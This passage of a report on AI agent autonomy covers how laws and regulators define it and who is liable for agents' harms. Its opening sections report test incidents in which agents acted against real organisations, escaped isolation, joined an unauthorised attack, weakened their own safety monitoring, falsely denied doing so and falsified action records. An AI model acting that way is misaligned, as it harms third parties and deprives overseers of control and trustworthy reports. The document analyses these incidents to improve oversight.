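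Irregular had a similar problem in tests of Anthropic's models. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) reports that a naming error led models in three test runs to act against real organisations. One company with no connection to the test had its live database exposed to a model. The models were allowed to use the internet, but that permission did not cover those organisations.

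AI agents also took unintended actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Scientific American attributes 17 of these actions to runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents sent malicious files to real people. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had misconfigured some of the prompts. In some runs, however, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

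Testers often loosen limits to find out what a model can do at its best, so these incidents do not show how often agents overreach in ordinary use. The incidents also raise a legal question. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts disagree about how EU law applies to models still in testing.

### Capability, poor limits or misunderstanding?

One explanation is that greater capability weakens limits. To assess it, it helps to separate trying from succeeding:

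overreach rate = share of runs that try to cross a limit × share of those attempts that succeed.

Capability clearly affects success. OpenAI's agents escaped isolation by combining several previously unknown software flaws, and a much weaker model would probably have failed however many times it tried. The agents also worked together to reach milestones that Wijk and colleagues believe a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even if it had run for a very long time.

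It is less clear whether greater capability makes agents try to exceed their permissions more often. OpenAI found that agents probed off-limits systems and communicated without permission more often as one training run progressed. That run contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack. But training can make a model more skilful while also rewarding some of its cheating, so the increase does not show that greater skill makes agents try more often.

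Another explanation is that people specified the limits badly or failed to enforce them. The naming error and the apparently misconfigured Gemini test fit this well. So does OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation without the monitors it used elsewhere. OpenAI believes those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It later found that the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is the best evidence that capability alone did not cause the attack, because instructions and software can be changed without changing the model.

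A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. If one agent in 100 would otherwise overreach, the reduction leaves one in 10,000, so a company that launches 50,000 agents should still expect about five to overreach.

The third possibility is that agents misread their scope. Gemini is the clearest example because it reportedly stopped each time, although the evidence for what it took the sites to be comes from Google. Misreading does not explain the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face after noting that it was unauthorised. The October 2026 ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.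 One of the agents falsely denied what it had done, which is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding. Over-persistence need not involve misreading either, because an agent may recognise a limit and carry on.

These explanations can all apply to the same incident. A tester's naming error may lead a model to mistake a real company for its target, but the mistake is harmful only if the model is capable enough to break in.

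A laboratory could separate them by giving weaker and stronger models the same solvable tasks, tools and permissions, then changing one limit at a time. In this invented example, each row covers 1,000 runs.

| Model | Limits | Runs that try to cross them | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Original | 50 | 1 |
| Stronger | Original | 50 | 20 |
| Stronger | Original, with the scope stated more clearly | 10 | 4 |
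| Stronger | Original, with firmer enforcement | 50 | 1 |

Under the original limits, both models try equally often, but the stronger one succeeds 20 times as often because it is more capable. Clearer wording prevents 40 of the 50 attempts, so most of them came from misunderstanding. Firmer enforcement doesn't reduce the number of attempts, but it stops nearly all of them from succeeding. If the stronger model had tried 200 times under the original limits, the laboratory would also have to ask what in its training made it more inclined to try.

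The published incidents cannot replace this experiment. The UK institute's counts of 17 actions by one model and two by another, for example, are comparable only after dividing by the number of runs, and both models are very capable. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. For a comparison like the one above, the logs would also need to include failed attempts and the many runs in which nothing went wrong.

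### Checking the stated level

Feng and colleagues are right that a developer can choose what level of autonomy to permit. Whether the system stays within that level depends on how well the limits work and how people respond to the system. A stated permission level is therefore evidence of how autonomous a system is only if someone enforces it and checks what happens in use.

Officially, OpenAI's agents had no internet access and could not contact one another. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

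OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such checks depend on accurate records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small and obvious tests, but a company that relies on such records should keep a copy where its agents cannot change it.

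## How laws and regulators define autonomy

A company that lets an AI agent act alone may need to know whether the law counts the agent as AI, how closely someone has to supervise it, and who is responsible if it causes harm. Lawmakers use autonomy to answer all three questions, but one definition of it is unlikely to work well for all of them. A definition of AI should usually be broad, because the rest of the law does not apply to systems outside it. A rule about supervision has to distinguish systems that act mostly alone from systems that rarely do. A rule about responsibility has to stop people from using a system's autonomy as an excuse.

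### What counts as AI in the EU

Most of the European Union's AI Act concerns "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate ..." and may adapt after people start using it. The system has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

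Because of the word "may", a system that never adapts can still qualify, but autonomy is required. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with the ability to operate without human intervention. This description combines independence in operation with the capability for it. The definition depends on how the makers designed the system, regardless of how much autonomy it exercises in use. If an employee stops reading the emails she approves for an email agent, the agent becomes more autonomous in practice, but it was already an AI system under the definition.

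The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require only a small degree of autonomy for a system to count as AI. This requirement excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control, with people operating every function. A system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no human has manually controlled or exactly specified, even if a person has to supply the input each time.

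A translation program easily meets this legal definition of autonomy. Someone pastes in a sentence and presses a button, but nobody specifies the wording of the translation. The same program would be at L1, the lowest level, on Feng and colleagues' scale, because its user starts every task and decides what to do with the result.

Read literally, the test would also cover a pocket calculator, because a user who enters 17 × 23 hasn't specified 391. Calculators fall outside the Act because the definition also requires inference, and recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. This exclusion also covers a basic thermostat, however long it runs unattended. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and it is hard to think of a system that infers its outputs when a person has already specified all of them. The autonomy condition therefore excludes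 almost nothing that meets the inference condition.

The low threshold does little harm, because the definition only determines whether the Act can apply. The Commission expects the Act to impose no duties on the vast majority of AI systems, since the duties come from other provisions, such as those on high-risk uses. But a regulator can infer almost nothing about how autonomous a system is from its classification as an "AI system". The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union could read the condition more strictly.

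### The OECD and UK versions

The EU based its wording on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's 2019 definition says that an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A separate sentence says that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, pointed out that the list of outputs arguably left out systems that generate content, such as pictures, and that a draft of the AI Act had added them. The OECD added content to its list in 2023.

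The OECD and the EU still use autonomy differently. The OECD uses it to describe how AI systems differ, stating in its current text that they "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The EU moved autonomy into the criteria that define an AI system, and the Commission treats it as a necessary condition. Wording that allows for varying levels of autonomy makes a weak test, because a system with very little autonomy can pass it.

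The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, described AI by two characteristics that cause problems for regulators, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving it a fixed legal definition. Adaptive systems learn patterns from data and can draw inferences that their programmers did not foresee, so their results may be hard to explain. Autonomous systems can make decisions without a human's express intent or ongoing control, so it may be unclear who is responsible for those decisions.

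The UK paper's "adaptivity" is broader than the EU's "adaptiveness", which means learning that continues during use. The UK term also covers systems that their developers train once and never change. The UK's idea of autonomy, however, is narrower than the EU's. A translation program, for example, generates text that nobody specified, which is enough for the EU's definition, but it hardly makes decisions outside its user's control, so it fits the UK's definition poorly. The UK's definition is more useful for spotting systems that might need new rules, but it would be harder to apply as a legal test because people could disagree about what counts as ongoing control.

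### How the AI Act treats agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that people use the term inconsistently, but broadly agree that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may affect it. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and counts as an AI system once it has an interface. "General-purpose" is the Act's term for models of significant generality. The Commission concludes that the existing rules for models and systems also cover agents, including bans on harmful manipulation and transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content.

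Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU AI Act deliberately has no special category for agents, and find that agents meet every part of the Article 3(1) definition of an AI system. They read "varying levels of autonomy" in that definition as covering both an agent that needs confirmation for every action and one that needs none, so both fall within the Act, but the phrase doesn't distinguish between them.

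Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be in proportion to its risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. A model's autonomy can also affect whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. But the Act provides no scale for measuring autonomy. One company might measure the autonomy of its recruitment agent by how many steps it takes alone, and another by how often a manager rejects its suggestions. They could give similar agents quite different oversight and both believe they had followed Article 14. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

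The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. According to the law firm Ashurst, a DRCF paper sets out a five-level "spectrum of autonomy": tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The paper treats the last two as largely theoretical. The labels could easily cause confusion because the "operator" here is the AI, while on Feng and colleagues' scale it is the human user of the least autonomous kind of agent.

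Another law firm, Wiggin, reports from the same DRCF work that businesses would prefer duties that reflect both what a system does and how autonomous it is, rather than a simple division between agentic and non-agentic tools. A company's duties would then not jump suddenly when it adds one tool to a chatbot, but the company would need to know how regulators intended to measure autonomy.

### Singapore's agents and the Pentagon's weapons

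Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It separates an agent's "action-space", meaning the tools and systems it can use, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can choose the way it reaches a goal. An agent's autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how involved people are. A laboratory could tell its purchasing agent to order ten boxes of gloves from a named supplier, or to keep the stockroom full. The second instruction gives the agent more autonomy, even if it has the same access to suppliers' websites.

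The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's action-space and autonomy before deploying it. It also advises them to decide which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones, and to check that the approvers are still paying attention. This advice is more useful for planning oversight than the AI Act's definition because it identifies things a company can change. The framework sets no threshold above which an agent counts as autonomous, and it doesn't need one because it is voluntary.

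The US Defense Department requires extra approval for certain weapons, so it needs a cut-off for autonomy. Its Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a tank its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, while a drone that finds a tank and attacks it is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and could call it off.

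With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. The requirement for human judgment also applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

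This definition works as a cut-off because it covers only two functions, choosing a target and attacking it. A drone can navigate, avoid obstacles and land by itself without being an autonomous weapon. The definition would be far too narrow for AI in general, since almost no AI system selects or attacks targets. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so an agent that broke into an enemy's computers unaided would not count as an autonomous weapon.

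### Who answers for what an agent does

Older laws often assume that a person is in control. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) uses a fatal accident to show why having a driver may not settle who is responsible.

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard, but the car's emergency braking was switched off. Uber expected the safety driver behind the wheel to intervene, but the system had no way to alert her. Police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television programme for the previous 20 minutes. Chesterman notes that the car was in theory at level 2 of driving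 automation, at which the driver must watch the road, but its driver behaved as if it were at level 3. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In the UK, an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law stays the same however autonomous its AI agent is. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that, according to the DRCF's foresight paper, no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. If autonomy reduced responsibility, a company could lower its legal risk by supervising its systems less. On 30 October 2026 the DRCF's four regulators followed the foresight paper with *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. In November they wrote jointly to ministers about what they expect from firms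 that sell such agents.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office, has taken the same position on agents that exceed their authority. It made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute after reports that agents had got past safeguards and reached outside systems during tests. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes one of the regulator's directors as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely adds that the regulator has not found anyone in breach.

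The competition regulator has gone a little further. Its research, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), found that greater autonomy in agents "also brings greater responsibility". These positions are compatible. A shop has the same duty not to mislead customers whether an employee or an agent answers them. But if nobody reads the agent's replies before they go out, the shop has to test the agent more and set firmer limits beforehand to meet that duty.

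Even when people remain responsible for what an AI agent does, it can be unclear which people are responsible. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". One company may train a model, a second may build an agent with it, and a third may deploy the agent. According to Digital Watch, the model's provider has a role in monitoring and emergency controls, the system's provider adapts those controls to the setting, and the deployer oversees the agent in use. A customer who loses money may not know which company failed, and each company has a reason to blame the others.

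Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was not foreseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

For example, a California university's AI purchasing agent might place and cancel the same large order 40 times, and a small supplier might lose money preparing the goods. The university could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted alone. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellations, or that a fault in the supplier's website caused them. Arguing that the agent acted alone is fairly similar to arguing that nobody could have foreseen its actions, so courts will probably have to decide how far defendants can use foreseeability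 to make the banned argument.

AB 316 also uses autonomy in its definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that vary in their level of autonomy. Because this definition is broad, the same rule applies at every level, and a defendant gains nothing by arguing over exactly how autonomous its system was.

### Several problems under one name

Chesterman objects that people treat autonomy as a single quality when it raises at least three separate problems. With driverless cars, the main difficulty is managing risk, which means deciding how safe the cars must be and who pays for accidents. Autonomous weapons also raise the moral question of whether a machine should ever make some decisions. With algorithms that decide people's rights or benefits, the concern is legitimacy, especially when a public authority hands its powers to software.

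These problems have different solutions. If driverless cars became ten times safer than human drivers, much of the worry about risk would disappear. Making a weapon ten times more accurate would not satisfy someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill. An algorithm might assess every benefits claim correctly and still leave applicants without an official who can explain the decision and answer for it. Lowering each system's autonomy by one level would not address these objections equally well either. A person who glances at each benefits decision might catch some errors without giving any applicant a better explanation.

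Chesterman's objection is strongest against general rules for "autonomous systems" and weaker against the AI Act's definition, which leaves such problems to other provisions. It also explains why the Pentagon's definition works so badly in other fields. Selecting and attacking a target matters in law because killing is morally grave, and a spreadsheet agent has no equivalent function.

### Levels or loops

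Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to levels of autonomy and call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They compared eleven laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including the AI Act, the OECD's definition and a 2020 Singaporean framework. In their account, a developer creates an agent by putting a model in a loop, where the scaffold carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They want regulators to examine the loop, the agent's tool permissions, its standing instructions and the barriers that isolate it from other systems.

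Much of this is right. A smaller, older model that runs in a loop and has permission to edit a database can do real damage, while a very advanced model that only writes text cannot change the database. A rule that covered only the most advanced models would miss the smaller one.

Autonomy can still have levels. Osmond and Jego describe it as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. A program could require confirmation before every purchase, only before purchases above £500, or never. The loop would be the same in each case, but people would be involved to different degrees. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition of agentic AI refers to "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

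A test based on loops would also miss some highly automated decisions. A bank's model can reject a loan application in a single calculation, without using tools and without any employee seeing the application. Osmond and Jego could reasonably reply that such a model is not an agent and that other laws should deal with it, but then the loop test would only identify agents, not define autonomy in general.

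They also argue that the AI Act's separation of providers from deployers breaks down when a company takes someone else's model, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. Nannini and colleagues answer this fairly well by pointing out that the Act regulates the model and the agent built on it separately, and that the two can have different providers with different duties. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both its provider and its deployer. Working out which company caused a particular failure may still be difficult.

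The main defence of the AI Act's neutral wording is that it lasts longer. Nannini and colleagues explain that legislators based the definition on what systems do so that they would not have to keep revising it as designs changed. They add that the great majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design is a poor guide to the legal risks. Those risks depend more on an agent's field, its effects on the outside world and whose rights it affects.

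Neutral wording can still become outdated, as the OECD found when its list of outputs did not include content. The phrase about levels of autonomy has lasted better, partly because it is too vague to exclude much. O'Shaughnessy suggests that legislators define AI broadly and let regulators write precise definitions that they can update more quickly. For autonomy, this would mean keeping the AI Act's definition and covering loops, permissions and approval steps in guidance.

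### A spam filter, a credit scorer and a purchasing agent

The entries in this table apply each definition to a typical system, and some are open to argument.

| Test | Spam filter | Credit scorer | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough autonomy for the EU's definition? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system in the EU? | Yes | Usually, but unclear for simple statistical models | Yes |
| Autonomous in the UK's 2023 sense? | Yes | Only if nobody controls the decision | Only if staff don't control each order |
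| Runs in a loop with tools, as Osmond and Jego describe? | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission uses a spam filter as an example of a system that learns from labelled data. Developers train it on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and it then sorts new messages without anyone approving each decision. That may make it the most autonomous system in the table in terms of human involvement. It is also one of the least worrying, because its typical mistake is to put a legitimate message in the junk folder, where the user can still find it.

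A credit scorer estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Nobody specifies the score, so the scorer has enough autonomy for the EU's definition, but it may fail the inference condition. The Commission's guidelines exclude some systems based on well-established methods and mention logistic regression, a statistical technique that lenders have used for decades. The passage is about systems that speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a lender's scoring model. If it does, a simple scorer could fall outside the Act, even though the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

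Simple methods can do serious harm. O'Shaughnessy's example is the algorithm UK regulators used to set school exam grades in 2020. It relied on decades-old statistics, and public anger over its results led senior officials to resign.

The credit scorer's autonomy also depends on what the bank does with the score. Under the Commission's guidelines, a suggestion is a recommendation if a person evaluates it and a decision if the bank applies it automatically. A score is harder to classify when an employee officially decides but almost always follows it. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered a similar problem under EU data protection law, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court therefore considered how people use a system's output, which is not part of the AI Act's definition.

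The purchasing agent counts as an AI system in the EU under all three of the laboratory's possible arrangements, because even if staff place every order themselves, the agent still produces a shopping list that nobody specified. Singapore's framework distinguishes between the arrangements because staff are less involved in each successive one. How the UK's 2023 description applies depends mainly on whether staff who approve each order really control what the agent buys.

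Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under UK financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange borrowing, make payments or invest for people. If a developer added a "buy now, pay later" option to a consumer version of the agent, it might need to deal with the financial regulator for the first time, because the agent would now be arranging credit. This could happen even if the agent needed as many approvals from its user as before.

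## What makes regulatory duties apply

A regulatory trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply, such as the purpose of a system, the amount of computation used to train its model, or the absence of a person who reviews its decisions. A good trigger is easy to check and closely related to the harm the regulator wants to prevent. Few facts meet both conditions. A developer can report the size of a training run fairly precisely, but a regulator can't tell from that figure what companies will do with the model. Regulators can rarely see how carefully a reviewer reads each decision, although this matters a great deal.

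Suppose a company sells a program that summarises documents. The company then adds a feature that ranks job applicants, which gives the program a new purpose. It also connects the program to email and payment tools, which increases the program's agency, and replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, which increases its capability. Whether any of these changes brings new duties depends on what triggers duties under the regulation.

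### Intended purpose

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the EU regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The most demanding duties for systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. The others have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

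A system's intended purpose is the use its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Regulators therefore look mainly at these materials. The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities, and must meet the high-risk requirements before putting the system on the market. These duties do not depend on anyone having used the system. They start to apply in December 2027 for the Annex III uses.

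A system's level of autonomy makes almost no difference to whether it is classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has "no effect on the classification", because a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by promising oversight. One example is a tool that gives recruiters a list of the "top 5 candidates". The recruiters can override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a main input to their decisions.

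A provider can claim an exemption if its system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for can qualify. Profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance at work, rules out any exemption.

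The document summariser could fall on either side of this line, depending on what it does with CVs. Converting them to a common format is probably preparatory, while scoring them for suitability is high-risk. Summarising them is harder to classify because the program has to choose what to leave out. If it drops one applicant's voluntary work and keeps another's, it could affect the shortlist without producing a score. The European Commission does not accept labelling material "useful" or "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, which suggests that a selective summary could be high-risk too.

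Classifying systems by intended purpose can also leave very autonomous ones out of the high-risk class. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and proposed delivering products in person. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and ordered live fish. Such an agent sets prices and spends money, but it would not be high-risk under Annex III, which does not list running a vending machine. A program that can only print a ranked list of job applicants would be high-risk. This is defensible, since losing a chance of a job is usually worse than losing a vending machine's revenue, but it means that a provider can make an agent much more autonomous without changing its class.

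Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role. An adaptable agent fits none of these assumptions well. An agent that can browse the web, write, and use other software can do hundreds of jobs that its provider never listed. Before the draft guidelines, it was unclear whether a provider could keep such an agent out of the high-risk class by stating a purpose that isn't high-risk.

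In draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes to treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that providers may find it hard to overcome. Hogan Lovells, also a law firm, calls the proposal a "very significant expansion" that could cover chatbots and agents. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

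Under this approach, a company that advertises its summariser for "any document in any department" might have high-risk duties before anyone uses it to rank job applicants. A competitor with an identical program could avoid those duties by clearly ruling out recruitment use in its contract, instructions and advertising. If an employer then adapted the competitor's program to rank applicants, the employer could legally become its provider and take on the duties.

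The original provider would normally have to supply technical documents, explain known weaknesses and give access for testing. But, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the provider has no such obligation if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The employer, which probably knows least about how the system works, could then have to show that it complies without the provider's help. That may be fair to a provider whose customer ignored a warning, but it doesn't help the applicants.

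Providers could also try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts. One agent might extract facts from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third draft the invitations. The European Commission would assess the agents together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, even if each would be exempt by itself. This approach closes the loophole when one company designs the whole system. It will be harder to apply if an agent chooses other companies' agents mid-task, because nobody may have described the combined system in advance.

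A program's purpose can also change without leaving a document for regulators to find. A recruiter could paste 40 CVs into the summariser and ask for the best five. The program's advertising would stay the same, and the authorities might learn of the new use only if an applicant complained.

### Training computation as a stand-in for capability

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has capabilities at that level if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. This duty can therefore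 apply before training ends, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception.

A rule of thumb shows what the number means:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The extra text probably makes the model somewhat better, but its abilities need not change dramatically.

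The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having wide reach. The criteria also include the results of capability tests, which can take into account how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it can access.

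Annex XIII gives no weights for these criteria and no scale for autonomy. Its references to autonomy and tools are also hard to apply, because a model has few tools until someone builds a system around it. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2026) explains that one model can carry different risks in different scaffolds, for example if one gives it full command-line access and another gives it only a few restricted file tools. The Commission would have to decide whether to judge a model by the tools its developer supplies or by those its customers are likely to add.

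A major advantage of using training computation as a threshold is that developers can calculate it before training. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a model below the threshold may come to match older models above it. A model can also improve after training if it gets more time to reason or a better scaffold. Conversely, an inefficient training run could produce a mediocre model that exceeds the threshold.

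These errors matter less if the trigger only starts an investigation. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers who follow it test models in ways that bring out their abilities, including with tools and scaffolds. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and restrict or withhold the model if it is not. A crude threshold can thus lead to a much better test of what an agent might do, but not for a dangerous model below the threshold unless the Commission notices and designates it.

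### California's SB 53 and the companies' own thresholds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced these wider disclosure rules in July 2025 and described them as a requirement for the largest AI companies.

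SB 53 uses computation and revenue to determine which developers it covers, but autonomy affects what those developers must look for. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cases where a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A regulator can check computation and revenue fairly easily, but the developer has to investigate autonomy, which requires access to the model.

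Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small laboratory could train a model as capable as a large company's. It may be a better measure of which developers can afford the paperwork. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that it would impose strict standards based on model size without properly considering whether people used the systems in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The same objection applies to SB 53's computation threshold, but less strongly, because disclosure costs a developer less than a strict safety standard would. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

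Because large developers must follow their own frameworks, a threshold a company chose for itself can have legal force. Some of these thresholds concern autonomous capability. Feng and colleagues observe that earlier frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds at the ability to complete particular multi-step tasks autonomously, such as AI research. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. When a model crosses such a threshold, the company is committed to stronger security or safeguards, whether or not any customer will let the model work alone.

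Companies can also revise their thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a risk category. Its April 2025 version tracked AI self-improvement instead and moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research. The change may have been justified, but a regulator that relies on company thresholds has to check for revisions.

### Certificates for permitted autonomy

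A regulator could instead make duties depend on how much autonomy an agent is permitted. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment. A government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company could issue them.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent will stay at or below a given autonomy level. For an L3 agent, the evidence might be records showing that it consults its user at the right moments. The certifier would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to improve the agent or the argument.

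A change to the model, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent should ask permission. The developer would have to apply again, though the certifier could handle small updates quickly.

This proposal measures autonomy more directly than the AI Act does, but a certificate would not create any duty unless a law, a customer or an insurer required one. The proposal also doesn't account for the stakes, although an L5 agent that sorts holiday photographs is less worrying than an L2 agent that helps run a power station. A certificate states an agent's maximum level of autonomy, so an agent whose user can switch off approvals would presumably need one for its most autonomous setting, even if most users never choose it. A certificate for a lower level could show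 that the agent asks for approval, but not that anyone reads the request.

Frequent updates make certification difficult in practice. A developer that changes its model every month and its tools every week may spend much of the year waiting for renewals, or the certifier may start approving them without much thought.

California is building some of the institutions that autonomy certificates would need. Xinhua reports that one law signed in September 2026, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. Another, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits after that. The audits check compliance with state law rather than levels of autonomy. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and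 international standards were still developing. Autonomy certificates would face the same objection, since there is no agreed scale of autonomy.

### Liability that moves with control

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, uses autonomy to decide who should be liable for harm. Its model is the UK's law on self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for how a car drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the technology. For civil claims, an insurer pays the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

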